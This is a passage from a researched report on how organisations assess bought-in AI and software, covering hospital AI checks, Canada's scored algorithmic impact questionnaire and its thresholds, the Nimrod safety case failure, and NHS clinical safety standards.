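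The UK's Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that provide AI tools for recruitment, and reported in November 2024 that it had made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. An employer would have had trouble learning this from a supplier's draft assessment unless the supplier already saw it as a problem. The auditors could inspect the companies' systems and records, which few customers can do.

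Neither exercise scored the quality of DPIAs. The European authorities investigated cloud use as a whole, and the British authority examined a single industry. Researchers have better material from Canada, which publishes its completed questionnaires.

### Can customers test what they buy?

A customer can write a good assessment only if it can get the facts and understand them. American cities have often failed to get the facts. *Disclosure or Marketing?* cites a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman analysed public records requests to 42 agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information about the algorithms they used, such as what training data the developer had used or which facts about a person went into a decision.

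The FactSheet was meant to fix this, but Nari Johnson and colleagues more recently found that agencies struggle to interpret suppliers' answers on such forms. Several of the ten public-sector people interviewed about the FactSheet wanted detail on training data and risks, but interviewees also recognised that a public body may lack the expertise to use that detail. Agencies often rely instead on security and management certificates, which are useful evidence of how a company runs its systems. However, a well-run company can still sell a tool that misunderstands people with strong accents.

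For hospitals there are national figures. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey that 2,174 American hospitals answered. Of these, 1,752 used predictive models, and most of those used at least one from the company that supplied their patient records system. The survey included questions about three local checks, each using the hospital's own data. The table gives the share that did each check on most or all of their models:

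| Local check | Hospitals using predictive models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% |
| Bias | 53% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

This was an improvement on the 2023 survey, in which 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Hospitals with more money checked more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

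The situation may be worse than the table suggests. About half of the hospitals that received the survey did not reply, and although the researchers adjusted for size, location and similar differences, they could not adjust for how careful a hospital was. One person answered for each hospital, and "evaluated for accuracy" could mean a study like Michigan's or a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. Even if the answers are accurate, a third of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked few or none of them in any of these ways.

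Those were predictive models, which a hospital can check by waiting to see whether the patient got sepsis. Generative AI is harder to check, because somebody has to read the summary and compare it with what the doctor and patient said. It has also spread faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was writing notes from recorded consultations. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from an outside company other than their records supplier, so many have other suppliers' claims to check as well.

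The most careful hospitals were slower to adopt generative AI. In the 2024 survey, 40% of hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models already used it, compared with 61% of those that did only one. Another 40% of the careful group planned to start within a year. They may have been taking time to work out how to test it, though their reasons aren't in the survey.

### Would the customer have done better alone?

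Suppliers' documents are clearly worse than they should be. More than half of the FactSheets contained no performance results, and three of Epic's tools did much worse when others tested them than the company's figures suggested. It is much less certain whether a supplier's draft is also worse than what the customer would have written alone.

None of these studies compares the quality of impact assessments by who wrote them. The fracture review comes closest, but it compares tests by who paid for them, and a test is only one part of an assessment. The Copilot assessments cannot settle the question either, because their writers differed in much more than whether they were the supplier or the customer. The 2024 review of privacy assessments included only four quantitative studies, so few studies are likely to have examined authorship.

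Whether the supplier or the customer writes the better assessment probably depends on the part of the form. A supplier should describe its own servers, subcontractors and settings better than a customer, who may get them wrong when starting from a blank page. The customer should do better at describing how its staff will use the tool and whom a mistake would hurt, as the NHS did with Copilot.

A customer can assess performance better than the supplier only if it runs a test. A hospital like Michigan, which has researchers and years of records, can write a far better assessment than Epic's draft. If a hospital that does none of the three checks had to write its own assessment without the draft, its staff would most likely look up Epic's figure and copy it.

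That second hospital may lose little by accepting the draft instead of writing its own, but its patients could still be much worse off than if someone had tested the system properly. Small councils and rural hospitals have the most to gain from a supplier's help with the writing, but they are also the least able to tell when that help is wrong. Epic's figures for patients deteriorating on the ward turned out to be about right, while its first figures for sepsis were wrong, and a hospital that had only Epic's documentation could not have known which to believe.

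## How does Canada's scored questionnaire work, and where can a supplier's answers change the result?

Since 2019, a directive has required Canadian federal departments to complete a scored risk questionnaire, the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), before they use software to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. Each answer earns points, and the total puts the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own required safeguards.

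Because the scoring is public, an outsider can work out how much a single answer affects the result, which isn't possible with a DPIA's ratings of "low" and "medium". Some answers depend on facts that only the supplier has. When a score is near the boundary between two levels, one such answer can determine whether an independent expert reviews the system.

### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire. As of May 2026 it has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide:

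| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All safeguard questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw score. Safeguard points do not reduce it one by one. They count only if they reach 80% of their maximum, which takes 62 points, and the tool then takes 15% off the raw score:

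- with 61 safeguard points or fewer, current score = raw score
- with 62 or more, current score = 0.85 × raw score

The tool expresses the current score as a percentage of the maximum, 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. The table summarises the 2024 text. The Secretariat has since renumbered parts of the directive, so some details may have changed.

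| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review (peer review) | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other traits | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice that the system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
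| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Explanation of decisions | General, published | Individual, for refusals and regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Backup plans | None | None | Required | Required |
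| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, consulting lawyers and telling people how to challenge a decision. But at Level I, no outside expert checks the department's work on these duties.

### How one more safeguard can remove the reviewer

Suppose a department buys a system that gets 48 risk points. That is 28.4% of 169, so the system is at Level II and needs an expert review. It stays at Level II if the department has 61 safeguard points, but with 62 the current score drops to 48 × 0.85 = 40.8, or 24.1%, which is Level I. The department then no longer has to get a review, tell people about the system or explain each refusal individually.

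The discount changes the level for any system near the bottom of a band:

- a raw score of 43 to 49 drops from Level II to Level I
- a raw score of 85 to 99 drops from Level III to Level II
- a raw score of 127 to 149 drops from Level IV to Level III

The second drop may matter most to the people affected, because at Level II a person no longer has to make the final decision.

These ranges assume that Level II begins as soon as the score passes 25%. The official bands run from 0% to 25% and from 26% to 50%, so they don't cover scores between 25% and 26%. A comment on GitHub, where the government publishes the tool's code, gives the bands in points for an older version with a maximum of 126. Level I ended at 31 and Level II began at 32, which is 25.4%, so the boundary seems to be 25%. The guide doesn't explain rounding either. In one published assessment, 28.05 appears as 28. A raw score of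 50 would become 42.5, which is Level I if the tool rounds down before choosing the level and Level II if it doesn't.

The guide also says that carrying out safeguards "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This statement and the discount can both be true because they apply at different times. Once the questionnaire has produced a level, a department cannot lower it by doing what the level requires, so a Level II system is still at Level II after its expert review. Only a new AIA can change the level, and every department has to complete the AIA twice, once at the start of the design phase and once before launch. Safeguards that it adds in between can earn it the discount the second time, and it publishes the second result.

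There is a reasonable case for the discount, since it encourages departments to keep good records and consult people, and 80% is a demanding threshold. But a department that wrongly claims a safeguard can lower its system to Level I, which has no expert reviewer. It then avoids the check most likely to expose the mistake, because a reviewer's first job is to check the department's answers.

### What happens when nobody knows the answer

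Under the guide, a department that does not know the answer to a question should "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for safeguards, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm gets no points, but not for risks, because an unknown risk is scored as the smallest risk on the list.

Suppose a system's true raw score is 46, or 27.2%. The supplier has not answered a question that accounts for four of those points, so the department picks the option worth zero. The score falls to 42, or 24.9%, and the system is at Level I without needing any safeguards.

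The two rules can also combine. A system with a true raw score of 53 is well inside Level II, at 31.4%. If a missing answer removes four of those points and the system has 62 safeguard points, its score falls to 49 × 0.85 = 41.65, or 24.6%, which puts it in Level I. Had the department known the answer, the discounted score would have been 45.05, or 26.7%, which is still in Level II.

A supplier therefore has a reason to say less. Explaining that its system draws on several sources of data may add four points to its customer's score, while not answering the question adds none. A supplier that says less isn't necessarily trying to lower the score. Many of the suppliers that completed American FactSheets were just as vague about their training data, even though no scoring rule rewarded them for it.

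The Secretariat presumably had the design phase in mind, when a department may not have chosen a product yet but still needs a provisional score. However, the guide does not limit the instruction to the first AIA. It also says that departments should answer every question so that the score is accurate, and be ready to produce evidence. If unknown risks were scored at the highest option instead, departments would have a strong reason to press suppliers for answers before launch.

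### Which answers depend on the supplier?

Published assessments show the points for each answer. The examples below come from version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which departments were using in 2024, so the current version may weight the answers differently.

| Question | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Is the algorithm a trade secret? | Risk | Yes 3, no 0 |
| Does the system use data from several sources? | Risk | Yes 4, no 0 |
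| Who collected the training data? | Risk | Outside company 4, the department itself 1 |
| Can the system produce reasons for its output? | Safeguard | Yes 2, no 0 |
| Does the audit trail record changes to the system? | Safeguard | Yes 2, no 0 |
| Does the audit trail show which version the department used for each decision? | Safeguard | Yes 2 |

A department can learn some of this by using the product, for example by asking for reasons and seeing whether any appear. But it cannot tell from use where the training data came from, or whether the supplier logs every change to a model that runs on the supplier's own servers.

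The 2024 text of the directive requires departments that buy proprietary software to make sure the government can access and test it, and can authorise outsiders to do so. But this right covers cases where a specific audit, investigation or court case makes access necessary, and filling in a questionnaire may not count. The guide also warns departments that trade secrets can restrict their access.

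A supplier could also complete the whole questionnaire and send its answers to each of its government customers, much as Accurx sends surgeries a partly completed DPIA. The online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, takes at least 35 minutes, displays the score, and lets anyone save the answers as a file and upload it again later. The supplier could check in advance which answers affect the score most, because the Government of Canada's notes on the tool's code explain that each answer's label contains its number of points.

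Anyone who wants a particular level can use the published scoring to work out which answers would produce it. There seems to be no public example of a Canadian supplier doing this. Publishing the scoring is still the right choice, since nobody outside government could otherwise check the results.

### The Secretariat's own hiring pilot

The Secretariat once assessed a supplier's product for its own use, and the result depended on a single point. It wanted to try software from Knockri on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. The software would transcribe candidates' recorded answers to interview questions, look for descriptions of certain behaviours and give each candidate a score.

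In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* dates to 28 February 2024, the system gets 33 risk points and 37 safeguard points. The maximums were lower then. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* puts them at 126 and 46, so the discount began at 36.8 points. With 37, the pilot just qualified. The table shows the published result and two alternatives:

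| Version of the answers | Raw score | Safeguard points | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33 | 37 | 28 | 22.2% | I |
| One safeguard point fewer | 33 | 36 | 33 | 26.2% | II |
| "Yes" to using personal information | 39 | 37 | 33 | 26.2% | II |

At least two of the 37 safeguard points are doubtful. The Secretariat claimed one for de-identifying personal information, which means removing the details that show whom it is about. But the method it described was to delete the information after five years, or earlier on request. Until then, the candidates would still be identifiable. It claimed another point for having carried out a privacy impact assessment, although the form lists the assessment's estimated completion date as April 2024, two months after the AIA was published. Losing either point would have put the pilot in Level II.

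The answer about personal information is harder to explain. The answer given on the form is that the system would not use any as input. Yet the input was recordings of candidates talking about their work, and a later answer on the same form calls the recordings and email addresses personal information. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used the same version of the questionnaire for a different system, using personal information added four points, and using it in decisions about the same people added two more. With six more points for answering "Yes", Knockri would have been in Level II even after the deduction.

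Many of the safeguard answers concerned Knockri's product more than the Secretariat's own procedures. The answers to eight questions about the audit trail earned 12 of the 37 points. If Knockri had told the Secretariat that its audit trail lacked one of the features in those questions, the pilot would have needed an expert review.

The supplier's influence is clearer in the written answers. The Secretariat called algorithmic bias a "minimal concern", partly because Knockri's documents showed that the software worked equally well for different demographic groups. It praised Knockri's "incomparable levels of customization and transparency" but also recorded that the algorithm was a trade secret. The form lists two Secretariat employees as the respondents and does not show whether Knockri supplied any of the wording.

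Other assessors in the same organisation took a more sceptical view. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* lists nine risks in the same pilot, including biased algorithms, inaccurate assessments and criteria that candidates might not be able to understand. The assessors did not know whether Knockri encrypted the data it sent to the Secretariat. They treated bias as a risk that needed safeguards, and they expected safeguards to reduce the risks to a low or acceptable level.

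The Secretariat planned more protection than Level I required. A human resources advisor would review every candidate, whatever the software's score, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead. Staff would also compare some of the scores with human ratings and, where technically feasible, look for differences between groups. Knockri had given its customer technical documents on bias, which is more than NEC did for South Wales Police. There is no sign that the pilot harmed anyone, and the Secretariat may have had good reasons for its answers that it did not write down.

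Even so, the organisation that maintains the questionnaire put its own system in Level I with answers that an expert would probably have questioned, and Level I did not require it to consult one.

### The same problem without a supplier

Departments can also reach a convenient score without a supplier's help. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old unemployment benefit claim would change the amount owed. Officials could then close the claims that the model marked "no change". The department assessed this model and later a similar one for its continuing workload. It seems to have built both itself.

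In Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier assessment, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model scored 27 points and was rated Level II. The later model scored 30 points but was rated Level I, mostly because the questionnaire had a higher maximum score by then. The department also changed one answer. It first said that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points, but it answered "No" in the second assessment.

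With those three points, the second model would have scored 33, or 26.2%, putting it at Level II. It is hard to see why it would attract less scrutiny than the first model, which was for clearing a backlog once, when the second was for about 300,000 recalculations a year. The form does not require a reason.

A reviewer might also have asked about the model's accuracy, which both forms give as 90% for identifying "no change" claims. The earlier form also gives the probability of a change as around 10%. If that means 10% of all claims, a program that marked every claim "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. The department may have meant something else, but neither form includes enough detail to tell.

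The second form also gives the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog, as the answer to six different questions, including why the system will have little effect on people's rights. It omits the earlier form's estimate of what a wrong answer would cost someone entitled to more money, which was a median of $300 and an average of $900.

### Who reviews a Level II system?

From Level II upwards, the department needs at least one outside opinion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) explains how to get it. Reviewers can come from:

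- federal, provincial or municipal government
- universities and colleges
- charities, advocacy groups, unions and professional associations
- private companies, which the guide calls "third-party vendors"
- an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies

Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience. The guide recommends several reviewers, because few people know enough about both machine learning and ethics. The directive's 2024 text let a department skip the consultation if it published the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

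A company that sells AI to the government may therefore review another company's AI. The guide does not expressly ban a supplier from reviewing its own product, but it treats any involvement in designing or introducing the system as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers have to disclose such conflicts. If the department decides it can't reduce a conflict enough to go ahead, it should not sign an agreement with that reviewer. The guide also advises departments to look outside their own staff for reviewers and to be wary of reviewing each other's systems.

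The guide also lists payment for the review as a possible conflict, yet the department pays for the review, finds the reviewer, writes the statement of work and provides the documents. The guide asks it to keep the fee fair and documented, and preferably to pay the reviewer's institution. These rules mostly limit the supplier's influence on the review. They do less to restrain a department that is eager to launch and can choose among experts, though a professor with no other connection to the project has little to gain from a favourable report.

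The reviewer first compares the AIA's answers with the available evidence and confirms the impact level. If an answer looks wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with it. The final report must include a statement on whether the level is correct. An expert who followed these steps with the Knockri form would have reached the answer about personal information almost at once.

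The reviewer may not be able to fully check the supplier's claims. Under the guide, reviewers should have access to the model "where possible" and should assess the documents, but need not repeat the tests. The department is responsible for obtaining documents from the supplier. If the only evidence on bias is the supplier's own summary, the reviewer can criticise it but may be unable to find the true error rate.

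The department must publish the review before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent this, it may instead publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer. A supplier that insists on confidentiality could therefore keep the detailed criticism of its product from the public.

### What the public record shows

Departments had published 22 AIAs by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, written for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, Kaye (2024) found that nearly half came from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but were still uneven. Information technology staff had written many of the early ones without much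 help from lawyers or experts on the people affected. Departments did not have to work with Deshaies's team, but he thought the results were better when they did.

Some of these documents have been useful. Kaye describes the immigration department's AIAs as the main public source on the software that helps process applications from immigration lawyer William Tao's clients. For one system, the department also published its analysis of effects by gender and other traits. Tao and his colleagues learned from it that travel history and country of origin affected how the system sorted applicants. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success.

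There seems to be no public count of the expert reviews, and no study of how often a reviewer has corrected a department's score. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review among the directive's challenges, and the detailed guide came out only in January 2025. Studies of the quality of AIAs are also scarce. Kaye's account relies on interviews, and two of the main interviewees ran the process.

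Some departments have not completed the assessment at all. In 2021 the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI hiring tools from Knockri and another company, Plum, to recruit executives without first completing an AIA.

In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them and found that outside suppliers had developed 38.1%, about 156, and departments had built 43.3% themselves. Microsoft alone accounted for 46. One large supplier's standard answers could therefore affect many departments' assessments, as with Microsoft's DPIA template for Copilot.

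Das and colleagues found few completed AIAs among the entries. They also cite a separate register from Western University in Ontario, where only 4% of 303 automated tools used by Canadian governments had a public government assessment. The other 96% did not necessarily break the rules, because the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and excludes anything still in testing. In the federal register, 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many of them translate text, search documents or help programmers. Of the 409 systems, 44% were still in development, including some of those for employees.

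But nobody can easily tell which systems are exempt and which are missing a required assessment. About a quarter of the entries do not list the data the system uses. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, despite years of public concern about it. Das and colleagues also found that many descriptions focused on speed and efficiency and omitted the possibility that the system could be wrong. A required field for each system's impact level, or the reason it does not need one, would let outsiders find the missing assessments and would take a department a few minutes to fill in.

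## What happens when the manufacturer writes the safety case?

Canada's questionnaire turns a department's answers into a score, but nobody has to explain why the system is acceptable. An assurance case must include that explanation, so a manufacturer has more room to persuade when it writes one. The best-documented failure of such a case concerned a military aircraft. England's health service tries to prevent similar failures by having the manufacturer and the customer each write a safety case.

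### A safety case for an AI note-taker

An assurance case needs arguments that connect its evidence to its claims. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives the example of a claim that a crew has flown recently enough to do its job. The argument is that somebody checks each person's flying record against a minimum before every flight. The evidence includes the orders that set the minimum and proof that supervisors inspect the logbooks every month. A logbook alone would not be enough, because it might be out of date.

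Suppose a doctors' surgery wants to claim that an AI note-taker is acceptably safe for writing up routine appointments. It could break that claim down like this:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence from the supplier | Evidence from the surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts rarely contain a serious error | The supplier tested the tool on appointments like the surgery's own | Error counts by type of error and by patients' accents | Its patients' ages, languages and accents, and a small local test |
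| Doctors catch the serious errors that do occur | They have time to read each draft while they still remember the appointment | Tests of the screen on which doctors review drafts | A sample of signed notes compared with recordings |
| Each note reaches the right patient's record | The software saves to the open record, and staff have the right one open | Tests of the link to the records system | How staff switch between patients, and any past mix-ups |
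| An update will not make the notes worse without anyone noticing | Somebody retests after each change | A list of changes, with test results for each version | A named person who repeats the local test |

The overall claim depends on the list of changes, which only the supplier can provide, and on whether doctors read the drafts, which only the surgery can find out. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error and the surgery writes 600 notes a week, so six drafts a week have one. If doctors catch 90% of these errors, one enters the records about every 12 days. If they catch 60%, it happens more than twice a week. The supplier's error rate is the same in both cases, and a supplier that drafted the whole safety case would have to guess what share of the errors doctors catch.

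The military manual deliberately offers no template that people could complete "with minimal critical analysis". It also warns against "apologetic" safety cases, which make the best argument that the existing documents allow. The maker of a note-taker probably has many test results on transcription and few on tired doctors, so its draft could easily cover transcription thoroughly but neglect how tired doctors use the tool.

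### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible were between 17 and 37 years old.

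A safety case should have found them. New rules in 2002 had made one compulsory for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that designed the aircraft, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

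BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, as reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation to do more work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave its customer and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and "deliberately did not disclose" how much was still open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures properly and apologised.

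The customer could have found the gaps by reading the reports carefully. But the Ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and it approved the work without checking it. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the crucial meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. It had never clarified what its role as adviser involved. Each organisation may have been somewhat reassured by the others' involvement.

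Some of the mistakes would have been obvious to people who worked on the aircraft. *MASSC Issue 3* lists several:

- According to the safety case, a system for detecting and putting out fires protected the area where the fire began. That area had no such system.
- The hot pipe was supposedly in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- The estimate for leaks from a fuel coupling was one in a million flying hours, which was far too optimistic given the fleet's own records.

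A crew member could have corrected the second point in a minute. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

The manufacturer's conflict of interest was only part of what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems did mislead its customer, but the Ministry's own team later reviewed the hazards BAE Systems had left open and rated the fatal one "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise was undermined because everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

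He recommended that the military write its safety cases itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Nimrod evidence supports involving those people more strongly than it supports doing the work in-house. The Ministry's team was in-house, but its members did not know how crews used the pipe and apparently did not ask.

Unlike most AI suppliers, BAE Systems was also trying to complete a contract rather than make a sale, because the RAF had owned the Nimrods for decades. An AI supplier that writes a safety case before the customer has bought anything has more to lose from an open hazard. The customer can at least ask for the number of open and unrated hazards on the first page. That count would have made the Nimrod handover meetings much harder to mishandle.

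### Why England requires two safety cases

England's health service has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for their customers. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with safety training, and to assess the risks. The organisation records the results in a hazard log and writes a report arguing that the product is safe enough.

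As in the note-taker table, the manufacturer writes one DCB0129 safety case for the product, and all its customers can use it. Every customer then has to write its own DCB0160 safety case, even if a nearby hospital has assessed the same product. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) spells out the argument that both standards imply. The top claim is that the software is safe to use in a defined care setting, and the supporting claim is that the organisation has managed and accepted the remaining risk from every hazard.

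For some products, NHS England's safety group also reviews the manufacturer's plan, report and hazard log before authorising release, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. In most cases, though, each customer has to judge the manufacturer's document itself.

### How often does the customer's document exist?

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital products each one used and which of the two safety cases it held. The replies covered 14,747 uses, counting each product once for every organisation that used it. Not every organisation answered every question, so the percentages below have slightly different bases and do not add up to exactly 100%.

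| Safety cases on record | Share of products in use |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Customer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The customer's own safety case was therefore on record for only about 22% of products. Where the organisation held the manufacturer's safety case, it had also written its own in roughly two-thirds of cases. This more encouraging figure suggests that organisations that ask for the manufacturer's document usually know about the customer's document too, and that the most common failure is having no process at all.

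Individual organisations can be well below the average. In a reply dated July 2026, Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust counted about 135 systems that needed the documents, and 11 of them (8%) had both. The trust included systems it introduced before the standards became compulsory, and noted that others might count differently.

A missing record does not prove that nobody did the work. One organisation said that suppliers should provide DCB0129 documents by default but that it did not record them. Two of the four researchers, Oskrochi and Keith Grimes, earn money from clinical safety services, so they have an interest in showing that the NHS needs more of these services. They declared this interest, and the numbers came from the NHS organisations. The study did not cover doctors' surgeries or social care, where many AI note-takers are used.

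### Does the second document add anything to the first?

Nobody seems to have compared customers' safety cases with the manufacturers' for the same products to see what the customers added. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of safety cases. They mention some that were barely altered templates and others that one organisation had copied unchanged from another, but they do not say how common these were.

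Habli and colleagues came closer to answering this question by holding workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers and reviewing 20 safety case reports on national and local systems. They found a systematic approach and real involvement by clinicians, but wanted deeper and clearer analysis of hazards. They also said there were hardly any good published examples to learn from. Two of the five researchers worked for NHS Digital, the body then in charge of the standards, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems. The study is now eight years old, and the reports it reviewed predate AI note-takers.

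A follow-up study, which BMJ Group announced in August 2026, found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study used 107 digital products, so with about 220 working days in a year, officers would have less than three days a year for each product, new or old. Even this is probably too generous, because many officers have other duties. Their training typically lasts 9 to 12 hours. An officer with so little time and training would be likely to start from the manufacturer's hazard log and change a few lines.

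That may be acceptable if they are the right lines. In the note-taker example, a surgery could copy the manufacturer's description of its tests and spend its three days comparing signed notes with recordings. An officer who spent those days rewriting the description of the servers would learn less, even though the document would be more original.

The researchers suggest combining a central assessment with local risk management, similar to how Dutch universities share an assessment of Copilot. They also want hospitals to be able to share their safety cases. Sharing would save work and let an officer see hazards that other hospitals had found, but it would also make it easier to copy an entire safety case.

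### Are the standards changing?

The current versions of the standards date from 2018. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England acknowledges that they do not deal adequately with newer technology, including AI and the "ambient voice" tools that write up consultations. It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care organisations and safety officers in the first half of 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to stay compulsory, and participants repeatedly called for better tracking of who complies. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. No revised standards seem to have appeared by early December.

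The legal duty is currently to "have regard to" the standards, which generally means taking them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. NHS England's guidance for organisations that adopt digital products, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, nevertheless calls them "legally required". Parliament has since strengthened the law so that a new information standard can impose a duty to comply, as of July 2025, and can extend that duty to IT suppliers, as of February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions, but they do not change the 2018 versions.

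A stricter duty would help most where people do not know that the present one exists. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) wrote that an NHS England letter about ambient voice tools had revealed how many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations. A duty on suppliers would also make it easier for a small surgery to obtain the DCB0129 document. It would not improve the surgery's own safety case, and a supplier facing more demands for paperwork might well offer to write that safety case as well.

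### Does arguing for safety blind the author?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the basic idea of a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe whatever supports one's existing view. Leveson would have engineers start by assuming that the system can cause harm, then look for the ways it could. She also pointed out that there was very little evidence that safety cases make anything safer.

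The Nimrod fits this description. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the team's task was to collect old documents showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have been looking for gaps. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism of military safety cases in general, calling them self-fulfilling prophecies. He wanted to keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", and he agreed with two engineers at the University of York that the argument should be "the risks are controlled", not "the system is safe".

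Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, also defend safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers, they accept that confirmation bias is a danger and try to counter it within the safety case itself. Anyone who doubts a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence records the doubt beside it as a "defeater". The author then has to refute the defeater, change the case or admit that the doubt remains. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later readers can see what the doubts were and how they were answered.

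One defeater for the claim that doctors catch serious errors might be that doctors sign the notes unread at the end of a late clinic. The surgery could check how long each draft was open before the doctor signed it. If many were open for only four seconds, reminding staff to read the notes would not be enough to support the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a surgery has no idea whether its doctors catch most serious errors, and puts the chance at 50%. Three months then pass without a complaint. With invented figures, say this would happen 95% of the time if the doctors were catching the errors and 80% of the time if they were not, since patients rarely see their notes. The chance that the claim is true rises only to

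0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

Now suppose the surgery plants 20 errors in practice drafts and the doctors find at least 18. If that would happen 80% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the chance rises to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

A supplier could truthfully write "no complaints from 200 surgeries" in its draft, which would look impressive but barely support the claim.

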